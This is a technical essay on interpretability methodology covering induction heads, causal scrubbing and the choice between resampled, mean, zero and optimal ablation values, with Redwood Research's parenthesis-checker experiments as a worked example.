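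Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report results for their three-token hypothesis separately for different kinds of token. On the 2022 selection, the average unexplained effect was 0.219 out of a total effect of 0.907, so the hypothesis explained about 76%. On uncommon tokens that had already appeared in the text, the figures were 0.777 and 1.444, or about 46% explained. The corresponding figures for the full dataset work out to 44%, not the 55.2% reported elsewhere in the paper, so these numbers need some caution. Even so, the choice of tokens seems to account for much of the gap between the studies.

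### What has held up in later work

Matching on several tokens also occurs outside Redwood's model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small. On random repeated text, head 5.5 put about 70% of its attention on the right token after a single matching token. Head 5.1 put less than 30% there after one matching token, but more than 70% after two or more.

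They also took real passages with a longer match and changed one token so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the right token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. In Redwood's model, both induction heads used longer matches. A graph that merges GPT-2 small's induction heads into one node would hide this difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5.

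The preference for longer matches also appears in Mistral-7B, a much larger model. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention to tokens that follow an earlier match with the current text, relative to the average attention at the same distance. The ratio was 1.71 after a one-token match, 3.80 after two tokens and 4.6 after three or more. Oskin did not ablate any heads to test the effects of this attention pattern.

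D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how two layers can produce such a pattern. They trained small transformers on sequences in which the next symbol depends on the last two. First-layer heads learned to copy the symbols one and two places back. The second layer then gave each earlier position $j$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(\beta_1 \mathbf{1}[x_T = x_{j-1}] + \beta_2 \mathbf{1}[x_{T-1} = x_{j-2}]\right)$$

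where $x_T$ is the latest symbol and each indicator is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If both coefficients are 2, a position has a weight of about 55 when both symbols match, 7.4 when one does and 1 when neither does. Partial matches therefore still contribute to the prediction, and they matter most when the full context has rarely occurred.

The standard account can be almost exactly right when the data require nothing more. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* uses data in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The researchers trained a reduced attention-only model in which the second layer's queries and keys could each use either the original symbols or the first layer's output. Of the four possible combinations, three stayed at zero during training, and the one that grew matched original symbols in the queries with first-layer output in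 the keys, as in the standard account. In their full transformer, which also had MLPs, the queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first MLP, although induction does not require it.

Further evidence suggests that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, though often on several at once. In a small transformer with three previous-token heads, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that each was enough on its own to give at least one strong induction head above-chance accuracy. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy on artificial induction prompts from 4.05% to zero, while ablating a matched random set of heads left it at 4.40%. The drop is in the expected direction, but accuracy was too low at the start to fall much.

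The claim that queries come from the current token's embedding had the lowest score of the three in both Redwood studies, and in some models it cannot be true. Masked diffusion language models fill in blanks using text on both sides, and every blank has the same embedding, so the embedding can't indicate what to look for. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) traces that information to first-layer heads that copy neighbouring tokens and help build both the queries and the keys.

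In large models, induction heads can match tokens that aren't identical. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that induction heads in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One such head matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and so predicts a line break. The looseness was entirely in the queries and keys, and the value side still copied the attended token. This fits Redwood's finding that values were the easiest input to explain.

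A single head's match can also have several independent sources. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the same model a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ended with "Aunt Mary". The heads that retrieved "Sue" matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary", as in the standard account. They also matched a representation of an aunt's or uncle's name in the query with the same representation in the key. In a simpler prompt about "Aunt Sally", removing this name representation from the keys of the relevant heads was enough to stop the induction, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

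## Where the replacement values come from

In each run, both studies of induction heads took all their replacement values from a single other sequence. They could instead have taken each value from a different sequence or used an average over many sequences. These choices test different claims, and some also give different results on two graphs of the same network, even when the researcher calls the same computation unimportant in both.

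### One input for all, or one for each

Redwood Research illustrates the options with a hypothesis that marks nodes V and Z as important. The unimportant nodes R and S feed into V, and the unimportant nodes X and Y feed into Z. A researcher can take all four replacement values from one other input, use one input for R and S and another for X and Y, or use a separate input for each node. Redwood considers all three experiments reasonable but says they correspond to slightly different hypotheses.

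When all four replacement values come from one input, they are consistent with each other, as in an ordinary run, and the researcher claims only that the behaviour does not depend on information about the current input from these nodes. With two inputs, the researcher also claims that the values reaching V need not be consistent with those reaching Z. With four, the claim extends to R and S, which need not be consistent with each other. For example, if R and S always have the same sign in ordinary runs, only the test with four inputs can give V a positive R and a negative S.

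Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take all replacement values from one input. By default, Redwood Research's causal scrubbing algorithm picks a new random input at each important node to supply the values of all that node's unimportant inputs, though a hypothesis can require one input throughout. Using separate inputs makes the hypothesis more specific and can make correlations easier to reason about, as in the parenthesis experiment. It also suits a proposed scheme in which an adversary may ask for certain terms to come from the same input.

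Redwood also expresses its default as a rewrite of the graph. It merges X and Y into one node and merges everything upstream of them too, so that a single path leads from the input to the pair. The pair then needs only one replacement input. A researcher who prefers to sample X and Y separately can leave them as two nodes.

Redwood does not go further and sample every unimportant node separately, for two reasons. First, this would remove all the usual correlations between nodes, so researchers would immediately have to add claims about which nodes belong together just to avoid a very high loss. Second, the rule is not well defined, because an equivalent graph with different nodes would lead to different sampling.

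### The same function with three different variances

For example, suppose a node $u$ is 2 on half of all inputs and −2 on the other half. Its mean is 0 and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 4. If the network outputs $u^2$, which is 4 on every input, the claim that $u$ is unimportant is correct, and replacing $u$ with its value on another input confirms it.

We can also write the node as two equal halves, $u = u/2 + u/2$, each of which is 1 or −1. If the test takes the halves from two independent inputs, their sum is 2 a quarter of the time, −2 a quarter of the time, and 0 half the time. The original network never produces $u = 0$. The variance falls to 2, and the average output also falls to 2 because the network now outputs 0 on half of the runs.

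With $n$ equal parts, each part is $2/n$ or $-2/n$ and has variance $4/n^2$. The variances of independent values add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u(x_i)}{n}\right) = n \cdot \frac{4}{n^2} = \frac{4}{n}$$

With 100 parts, the variance is 0.04, and the sum is nearly always within half a unit of 0. Sampling each part separately therefore approaches mean ablation as the number of parts grows.

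A different split has the opposite effect. Let $w$ be another quantity that depends on the input, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of $u$. Adding and subtracting $10w$ changes nothing:

$$u = (u + 10w) + (-10w)$$

The first part has variance $4 + 100 = 104$ and the second has variance 100. If the test samples them separately, the two copies of $w$ differ half of the time, and when they differ they don't cancel. The sum then ranges from −22 to 22 and has variance 204. The network's average output is also 204, although the original network outputs 4 on every input.

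The general rule for two parts is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_1 + p_2) = \mathrm{Var}(p_1) + \mathrm{Var}(p_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_1, p_2)$$

where the covariance measures how the parts vary together. Separate sampling removes the last term. The equal halves have a covariance of 1, so removing the term lowers the variance by 2. The parts with $10w$ have a covariance of −100, so removing it raises the variance by 200. Since 10 could have been any number, the variance can be as high as the researcher likes. An instruction to sample every node separately doesn't specify a test until someone has fixed the graph.

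Redwood's appendix gives a case in which such a split makes the hypothesis look better than it should. In the toy model where one neuron handles two variables, the interference term $2x_1x_2$ is the model's error. If both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error is 4, and it stays at 4 when the whole term takes its value from another input. If the researcher writes the term as $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2$ and samples the two pieces separately, the error falls to 2. Because the altered model now has a lower error than the real one, the hypothesis could leave out something that helps the real model without the test revealing it.

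### Redwood's default and the order of addition

Redwood's default prevents the mistake in this example, because both pieces feed the same addition and so share an input. But the results can depend on how the researcher groups additions. Suppose the residual stream is $e + a + b$, where $e$ is the important embedding and $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two unimportant layers. Let $a$ and $b$ always be equal, both 1 or both −1.

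If one node adds all three terms, $a$ and $b$ are unimportant inputs to the same node. They share a replacement input, and their sum has variance 4. The researcher may instead draw the residual stream as a running total, with one node for $e + a$ and another that adds $b$. The node $e + a$ is important because it contains the embedding. The algorithm picks one random input for $b$ at the final addition and a new one for $a$ when it reaches $e + a$, so the two values no longer have to agree and their sum has variance 2.

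Both graphs are ordinary ways to draw a transformer. Redwood's rule keeps the result from changing when a researcher divides one layer into heads, but not when the unimportant components are in different layers. A hypothesis tested with this rule should therefore state where the additions are in the graph, as well as which layers or heads are important.

### What one shared input preserves

With a single counterfactual input $x_c$, the parts of a node always add up to a value that the whole node can have:

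$$\sum_i p_i(x_c) = u(x_c)$$

The same holds if the parts combine in another way, such as by multiplication, because they all come from the same run. Splitting an unimportant node therefore never changes the result, provided that every part stays unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' first argument for reusing one input is that the parts that sum to an unimportant node should also be unimportant when taken together, and only a shared input guarantees this.

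Their next argument concerns splits that the network has learned. Suppose three nodes all compute the same function $f$ and a later node takes their average. If $f$ is always 2 or −2, so is the average. When the three nodes take their replacement values from one shared counterfactual, the later node still receives 2 or −2. When they use three separate counterfactuals, it receives 2/3 or −2/3 in three quarters of the runs. These values never occurred in training and may cause unusual behaviour further on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that residual networks often behave like such ensembles. Dropout, a training method that sets random parts of the network to zero, encourages this because it favours networks whose performance declines gradually as parts are removed.

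### Paths that cancel

A shared input can also make active components look idle. Take a network that outputs $f_0(x) + x$, where $f_0(x) = -x$ on every input in the dataset. The output is always 0. With a reference input of 5 and a counterfactual input of 2, the three possible tests give:

| Paths that receive the counterfactual input | Output |
|---|---|
| None | −5 + 5 = 0 |
| Through $f_0$ only | −2 + 5 = 3 |
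| Direct path only | −5 + 2 = −3 |
| Both | −2 + 2 = 0 |

Each path matters when tested alone, but the two appear unimportant when tested together. If the path through $f_0$ received 2 and the direct path received 7, the output would be 5, and the claim that the two paths are jointly unimportant would fail.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the hypothesis should pass. The layer $f_0$ may have learned to erase information that is irrelevant or harmful on this dataset. If so, an explanation of the network's predictions can leave out both the information and its removal. They limit the claim to this dataset because the cancellation may fail on other inputs. For example, if $f_0$ can't output anything below −10, an input of 20 gives 10 instead of 0.

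The argument is convincing for someone who wants a smaller model with the same outputs. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what the components do, because an erasing layer is part of the mechanism. A reply to a comment on Redwood Research's appendix describes a network with three components that compute $\sin x$, $\sin x$ and $-\sin x$. Suppose the hypothesis is that only the first matters. With a shared counterfactual, the test computes

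$$\sin x_r + \sin x_c - \sin x_c = \sin x_r$$

and the hypothesis scores perfectly, although it omits two components that each have a large effect. Taking those two components from separate inputs would expose them. So would replacing each of them alone, and a researcher can do that without giving up the shared input for the main test.

### Replacing nodes with means and zeros

Mean ablation and zero ablation use no particular counterfactual input, so the question of sharing doesn't arise. Both are also unaffected when a node becomes a sum of parts and the test replaces all of them. For the network that outputs $u^2$, the average output after each kind of replacement is:

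| Replacement values | $u$ as one node | Two equal halves | $u + 10w$ and $-10w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from one other input | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each from a separate input | 4 | 2 | 204 |
| Means | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are consistent but wrong about this network. Its output is always 4, so the information in $u$ is unimportant. The mean of $u$ is a value the node never takes, and the rest of the network responds to it differently than to the values $u$ does take.

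This is one of Redwood's objections to both methods. Another is that ablation can either raise or lower measured performance. Suppose a model gives larger answers when a certain module is at its mean, and the module carries no useful information on the data being studied. Mean ablation then worsens performance on examples where the model usually guesses too high, making the module look useful, but improves performance where the model guesses too low. These objections also apply to separate sampling on a very fine graph, because the sum of many separately sampled parts is nearly constant too.

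Mean ablation can also give different results on different graphs when parts multiply instead of adding. Llama 3 and many other recent models have gated MLPs, which multiply two vectors entry by entry. Suppose the two factors of an entry are always equal, and are equally likely to be 2 or −2. Their product is always 4, so replacing the product with its mean changes nothing. But each factor has a mean of 0, so replacing the factors with their means makes the product 0. Taking the replacement values from a single counterfactual input gives a product of 4 on either graph.

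Research from 2026 still uses all of these methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces everything outside a circuit with its mean, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resample ablation on the edges outside. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros in its main experiments but repeats them with means, because zero is an arbitrary value for most components. Zero is not arbitrary in the small models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which set all but the largest activations to zero at many points and use a form of normalisation chosen to keep zero special in the residual stream.

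The choice of replacement values matters more for some measurements than for others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over when other heads stop working. Its measure of success is 0.5 for a random ranking of heads and 1 for a perfect one. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. The paper's method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under every replacement rule tested. For this task, ablating heads in combination rather than alone made more difference than the choice of replacement values.

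### Where a constant belongs

Setting a single head to zero can also have the opposite effect from setting it to its mean. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a blog post, studies a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Setting one head to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, while setting the same head to its mean raised it by 7%. The percentages are rough because the post covers only one layer of one model, but the two methods gave conflicting results with all three autoencoders that the author trained.

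A likely explanation is that the head adds about the same amount to the feature on every input, and only zero ablation removes this constant. How a researcher writes the network can affect whether such a constant counts as part of a head.

In GPT-2, each head adds a fixed vector, the value bias $b_V^r$, to all its values. Since the attention weights for each query add up to 1, the average of the values contains exactly one copy of the bias:

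$$W_O^r \sum_{t'} A^r_{t,t'}\left(W_V^r h_{t'} + b_V^r\right) = W_O^r \sum_{t'} A^r_{t,t'} W_V^r h_{t'} + W_O^r b_V^r$$

The last term is the same at every position and on every input. It can therefore move out of the head and into the bias that belongs to the whole layer, $b_O$:

$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_r W_O^r b_V^r$$

*transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, a documentation page for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, calls this operation folding the value biases. It recommends folding because the constants make individual heads harder to interpret, and notes that "it doesn't matter which head a bias is associated with".

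That is true of the original network's output but not of its output after zero ablation. Suppose a head outputs 8 on the reference input, of which 3 depends on the text and 5 comes from its value bias. The rest of the layer adds 2. The part that depends on the text averages 1 over the dataset and is −2 on the counterfactual input.

| Replacement for the head | Layer output, bias inside the head | Layer output, bias folded into the layer |
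|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Value on the counterfactual input | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 8 | 8 |
| Zero | 2 | 7 |

Resampling and mean ablation put the constant back along with the replacement value, so the constant's location makes no difference. Zero ablation removes the constant only when it is inside the head, so in this example the head's measured effect on the layer is 8 before folding and 3 afterwards.

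The difference can arise from a software update. The older loader in TransformerLens processed a model's weights by default, while the loader introduced in version 3 keeps them as published. Researchers have to switch on a compatibility mode to get the earlier behaviour, including folded value biases. A script that sets GPT-2's heads to zero can give different results with and without this mode, although TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes the effect of folding value biases as "Same numerics, fewer parameters".

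Models without value biases, such as GPT-Neo, can also have this problem. GPT-Neo's layer normalisation adds a constant vector to each head's input, and the value matrix turns this into a constant in the head's output. When the library folds the normalisation into the attention weights, it creates value biases to hold these constants, and can then move them to the layer. Anyone who reports a zero-ablation result therefore needs to say how the software processed the weights.

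### Choosing the least harmful constant

If neither zero nor the mean is a neutral value, a researcher can search for one that is. In 2024, Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed replacing a component with the constant that does the least damage. Write $M(x)$ for the original network's output and $M_A(x, a)$ for its output when component $A$ has the value $a$. The optimal constant is

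$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\right)\right]$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance from the original output. Researchers find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. If the rest of the network is linear and the loss is squared error, the mean is already optimal. For the network that outputs $u^2$, the optimal constants are 2 and −2, both of which leave the output at 4.

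No replacement value chosen independently of the current input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of individual constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. This applies to zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from an unrelated input.

Li and Janson justify the method by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the network needed. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value itself, when it makes the network process the input as a different one or combines with other values in a way that never occurred in training. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and two labels, and one component carries the information about which input was given. Without that information, the network should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss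 of about 0.69. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

Their experiments suggest that spoofing usually accounts for the larger part of the loss from ablation. They ablated each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small separately, on a task where the model names the recipient of a gift. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation.

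The choice also changed Li and Janson's assessment of a circuit that other researchers had found by hand for this task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit with the same number of edges had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, an automated search found circuits that were smaller and had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because the researchers who found the circuit had studied the mechanism carefully. The argument has some force, but it depends on the hand-found circuit being nearly right, which is one of the things a test should be able to check.

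With optimal ablation, Li and Janson also ask a different question from Redwood's. Redwood describes a network trained with dropout that normally uses modules $M_1$ and $M_2$, but switches to a third module, $M_3$, when $M_2$ outputs zero. Setting $M_2$ to zero hardly affects performance, so $M_2$ looks irrelevant. But replacing its output with its value on another input affects performance, because the network then relies on the wrong value. For Redwood, this shows that zero ablation can miss a module that the network uses. Li and Janson want to know how well the network could do without the component, and by that standard the small effect is correct. They do warn that dropout encourages redundancy, which makes behaviour harder to locate. A comment on *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* concludes more generally that a clear enough question determines the right kind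 of ablation.

Splitting a node into additive parts doesn't change the best loss achievable with constants if the search adjusts all the parts' constants together. Those constants add up to a single constant for the whole node. Moving a bias doesn't change the best loss either, because $a^*$ shifts by the same amount.

Searching for each constant separately removes this guarantee. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, computes a constant for each component before using these constants to look for circuits. In the network that outputs $u^2$, suppose a researcher divides $u$ into equal halves and finds the best constant for each half while the other runs normally. With squared error as the loss, 1 and −1 are both optimal. If the search gives 1 for one half and −1 for the other, the pair is not optimal, because replacing both halves makes $u$ equal to 0 and the output falls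 from 4 to 0.

Copying a node raises a similar question, since each copy could have its own constant. When Li and Janson ablate edges instead of whole nodes, they could train a separate constant for every edge. None of these constants would contain information about the input, but they would add many trainable parameters and might let the altered network compute more than the original. Li and Janson therefore use one constant per node and send it along every ablated edge that leaves the node, so ablating all of a node's outgoing edges has the same effect as ablating the node.

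## When a finer split raises the score of a wrong hypothesis

Sampling the pieces of a node separately can make an altered network look better than the real one, as happened with the interference term in Redwood's toy model. In 2022, Redwood's researchers saw the same effect in their parenthesis checker, a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They took a hypothesis they knew was flawed and made it more specific without fixing the flaw, and its score rose seven points.

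### The parenthesis checker

The network is a transformer with three layers of two heads each, in which each token can attend to tokens before and after it. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if its parentheses pair up, each opening one with a later closing one. The network outputs its answer at an extra token before the string.

A balanced string passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test uses a running depth that starts at zero at the right-hand end of the string, rises by 1 at each closing parenthesis and falls by 1 at each opening one. This depth must never fall below zero. The string `())(()` has three parentheses of each kind, so it passes the count test, but it fails the horizon test because its depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0.

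Redwood's earlier, unpublished work suggested that the network tracks proportions rather than depths. Let $p_i$ be the proportion of opening parentheses from position $i$ to the end of the string. The horizon test at position $i$ passes if $p_i \le 1/2$, and the count test passes if $p_1 = 1/2$. In the example, $p_4$ is 2/3, so the horizon test fails at position 4.

In Redwood's account, head 0.0 (the first head of the first layer) attends equally to position $i$ and every position after it. It writes in opposite directions for opening and closing parentheses, so its output encodes $p_i$. The first two MLPs turn $p_i$ into a pass or a fail. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the result of the count test to the answer token, while head 2.1 detects whether there is a horizon failure at any position and outputs the result.

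A hypothesis about the roles of only these last three heads recovered 88% of the loss. The hypothesis recovered 93% after the researchers extended the count test to also check that the string begins with an opening parenthesis. They based their more specific claims about head 2.1 on this second version.

### One string, two strings or four

The first of these claims was that head 2.1 needs only the result of the horizon test at each position. The test of this claim may therefore replace the head's input at position $i$ with its value on any string that has the same result at $i$, drawing a new string for each position. These replacements recovered 77%.

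The input at a position is the residual stream after two layers, which is a sum of five terms:

$$h_i = e_i + a^0_i + m^0_i + a^1_i + m^1_i$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $a^0$ and $a^1$ are the outputs of the first two attention layers, and $m^0$ and $m^1$ are those of the first two MLPs. In Redwood's account, only $a^0$, $m^0$ and $m^1$ carry the result of the horizon test. The researchers tested this claim in two ways:

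| Source of the head's input at each position | Strings per position | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sum from one string with the same horizon result | 1 | 0.97 | 77% |
| $a^0 + m^0 + m^1$ from one such string, $e + a^1$ from any string | 2 | 0.81 | 81% |
| $a^0$, $m^0$ and $m^1$ from three such strings, $e + a^1$ from any string | 4 | 0.69 | 84% |

Each row permits more replacements than the row above it, so one would expect the score to fall or at best stay level. Instead, it rose from 77% to 84%. The standard errors of the losses were 0.05 or 0.06. Either step of the rise could be due to chance, but the whole rise is more than three times the standard error of the difference.

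### Why the score rose

Evidence of imbalance at one position is enough to make head 2.1 output "unbalanced", and the horizon test doesn't capture all such evidence. One reason is that head 0.0 also attends a little to positions before $i$. Take the string `((((()`. From position 5 onwards it has one opening and one closing parenthesis, so it passes the horizon test there. But if head 0.0 puts, say, 30% of its attention on the four earlier positions, which are all opening parentheses, it computes $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, which looks like a failure. The test of the hypothesis can insert this string's value at position 5 even when the reference string is balanced.

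If 5% of the permitted replacements contain hidden evidence of this kind, the chance that at least one of 40 independent draws contains it is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. The altered network did lean heavily towards "unbalanced". When the test drew one string per position, the average loss on balanced strings was 3.61. These strings make up 26% of the data, so they contribute about 0.94 to the total loss of 0.97.

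Now suppose that the hidden evidence consists of four equal units, one in each separately sampled term, and that the head reacts only to three units or more. If all the terms come from one string, a position still sets off the head 5% of the time. If they come from four strings, at least three of the four must contain evidence, which happens about 0.05% of the time. Over 40 positions, the chance of a false alarm drops from 87% to about 2%. The average amount of evidence per position is the same in both cases, but with four strings, enough of it rarely collects at one position to set off the head. The real terms are unequal, and one of them comes from an unrestricted string, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Redwood gives the same explanation, that separate sampling sometimes averages out the signal the hypothesis had missed. More generally, separate sampling lowers variance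 when the parts of a node vary together.

The researchers also repaired the hypothesis properly. They replaced $p_i$ with an adjusted proportion that includes the stray attention,

$$p^{\text{adj}}_i = b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\,p_i$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the proportion of opening parentheses before position $i$, and $b$ is the share of attention that goes there, which they estimated for each position and string length. They proved that the adjusted tests still classify every string correctly. With one string per position, this version had a loss of 0.68 and recovered 84%.

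Two different changes to the 77% hypothesis led to nearly the same score, so the percentages alone can't distinguish them. One change corrected the description of what the head detects, while the other kept the wrong description and hid its consequences.

Redwood's researchers concluded that the gains from splitting were not legitimate. A hypothesis that allows the terms to come from different strings also allows them all to come from the same string. When they do, both finer hypotheses become the same as the first and recover 77%. An artefact of this size matters because the study relied on gaps no larger than this elsewhere. For example, the hypothesis that head 0.0 supplies the count result to heads 1.0 and 2.0 recovered 88%, and the main evidence that head 0.0 mattered at all on these paths was that recovery fell to 84% when it was given a random string instead.

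Sampling terms together can also move a score the other way. In the two-string version, the term $a^1$ came from a different random string at every position. When the researchers took it from one random string for all positions, the loss got worse. Comparing only this last experiment with the 77% result would not have separated two effects. The term would no longer share a string with the other terms at its own position, which raises the score, but it would share one with $a^1$ at every other position, which lowers it. Redwood gives this as a reason for drawing unimportant inputs separately at each important node, though it reports that the choice made little difference elsewhere in the study.

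### An adversary who may add details

The parenthesis checker shows that ignoring a correlation can improve a network's performance, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis has left out nothing important. Redwood Research had hoped to check explanations of networks much as a program checks a mathematical proof, but came to suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. It proposes a weaker standard, which is to accept an explanation until somebody finds a consideration that overturns it.

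An adversary, which can be a person or a program, searches for such considerations and tries to add details to the hypothesis that change the score considerably. If the adversary succeeds, the hypothesis omitted something that matters. For the parenthesis checker, the adversary would only need to require that all the terms at a position come from one string. Redwood credits most of this idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment.

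An invented game in the same appendix gives a worse example of what the adversary can do. A network must guess the last bit of a scrambled number that it can't unscramble. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The network's best strategy is to guess in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5, and answer "I don't know" in hard ones. If half the rounds are hard, it averages 0.25.

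The false hypothesis is that the network answers correctly in hard rounds. The test may replace a hard-round input with any input for which the hypothesis predicts the same output. Half of the time, the replacement comes from an easy round in which the network guessed that bit, so the altered network answers correctly and scores 10. Its average in hard rounds rises to 5. In easy rounds its average falls to 0.25, because half of its guesses turn into "I don't know". Overall it averages about 2.6, ten times the real network's average.

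The adversary responds with a second hypothesis, that the difficulty of the round matters, and joins it to the first. Redwood defines the join of two hypotheses as one that allows a replacement only if both do. A replacement must now match the original in both predicted answer and difficulty. Hard rounds can only take values from other hard rounds, so the network declines again and the average goes back to 0.25, a change large enough to show that the first hypothesis is wrong.

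An equivalent definition uses graphs. The researcher gives the two simple models the same shape, adding nodes that only pass a value along where necessary. The researcher then builds a third model in which each node holds a pair of values, one from each simple model. In the game, the pair would be the predicted answer and the difficulty.

### Hypotheses that cannot be joined

Neither definition works if the adversary rewrites the network in a way that doesn't fit the original hypothesis. Suppose a network computes $(x + y)^2$. One researcher draws it with a node $s = x + y$, followed by a node that squares $s$. The adversary expands the square and uses nodes for $x^2$, $y^2$ and $2xy$. On the input (1, 1) the output is 4. If the adversary replaces $2xy$ with its value on (3, −3), which is −18, the output becomes $1 + 1 - 18 = -16$. No real $s$ has a square of −16, so this replacement has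 no counterpart on the first graph. The first hypothesis therefore neither permits nor forbids it, and the rule for joining gives no result.

Redwood considers this a serious gap because its researchers relied on rewrites in practice. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it. A related difficulty is that an adversary can keep adding details to a hypothesis until no replacements are allowed. To keep hypotheses specific, Redwood tentatively suggested a limit on how much they may reduce the randomness of the replacements.

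The joining problem reappears in a more general form in ARC's later work. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and estimates the expression's value. Their running example is a sum of twenty digits that nobody has computed. With no arguments, the estimate is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$, and a proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. Arguments are easy to combine in this example because each concerns a different digit, but the paper lists merging arguments in general, and protecting against cherry-picked ones, as open problems.

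By 2026 ARC had algorithms that estimate the average output of a randomly chosen MLP more efficiently than sampling. These algorithms start by assuming that certain quantities are independent. Where they aren't, the hope is that someone can supply an argument that corrects the estimate, which is much the same as what the adversary does. But a researcher at ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group does not completely understand what to do with such structure once someone has pointed it out, and has no non-trivial example that it fully understands.

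*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) avoids part of the problem by combining several simple models of a network and assigning each input to one of them. Inputs that fit none go to a trivial model, which is always accurate but explains nothing, and a hypothesis counts as stronger if it leaves fewer inputs there. This method doesn't require splicing two graphs together. Only one model applies to any given input, so an adversary can't use this method to add a second claim about the same computation.

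Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, drop the averaging instead. They call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's for every replacement that a continuous region of inputs can produce. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network and give the combination to a program that proves bounds on what neural networks can output. Dilution can't inflate such a result, because all the replacement values come from one input and the circuit has to stay within the tolerance even for the worst input. They report that, in standard vision models, even tiny changes to the replacement values break circuits found by sampling. But the method can't test whether values from different inputs can be mixed, which was the point of splitting the terms.

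An adversary that works by sampling also requires different statistics. If each unsuccessful attack has a 5% chance of looking like a success, twenty independent unsuccessful attacks produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) develops guarantees that remain valid when an evaluator chooses each new intervention based on earlier results.

### Worse than a constant guess

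Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis checker combined the claims about both tests and recovered 72%. Its loss (1.22) is higher than that of a constant guess (0.57). The constant guess would score about 87% on Redwood's scale, more than any hypothesis in the table above.

The researchers acknowledged this after publication and said they should have included the comparison, but they still considered the result meaningful. The replacements leave the network about as confident as usual, so each mistake incurs a heavy penalty. The researchers expected the altered network to do far better than a constant guess if someone first recalibrated it by multiplying its log-odds by one fitted number and adding another.

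Their accuracy figures support this. The altered network classified 82% of strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" gives 74%. Suppose we keep only its verdicts and assign each one a probability of 82%. The loss is then

$$-0.82 \ln 0.82 - 0.18 \ln 0.18 \approx 0.47$$

which is lower than 0.57, so the replacements did leave useful information in place. The margin is modest, though a correction that also used the network's degrees of confidence might widen it.

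*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* later also used recalibration, rescaling and shifting the final scores of its pruned circuits before measuring their loss. The paper says it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

Tao Lin, who wrote the software for Redwood's experiments, was not persuaded. Lin did not object to measures on which an explanation does worse than a constant, but thought others should not be expected to care about such numbers without extensive justification, including adversarial tests. Some months later, one of the researchers commented on Redwood Research's main post that they had been substantially mistaken to think they knew what the percentages meant, and thanked Lin for pressing the point. The researcher proposed using the score to search for explanations but judging them by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that fool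 the network.

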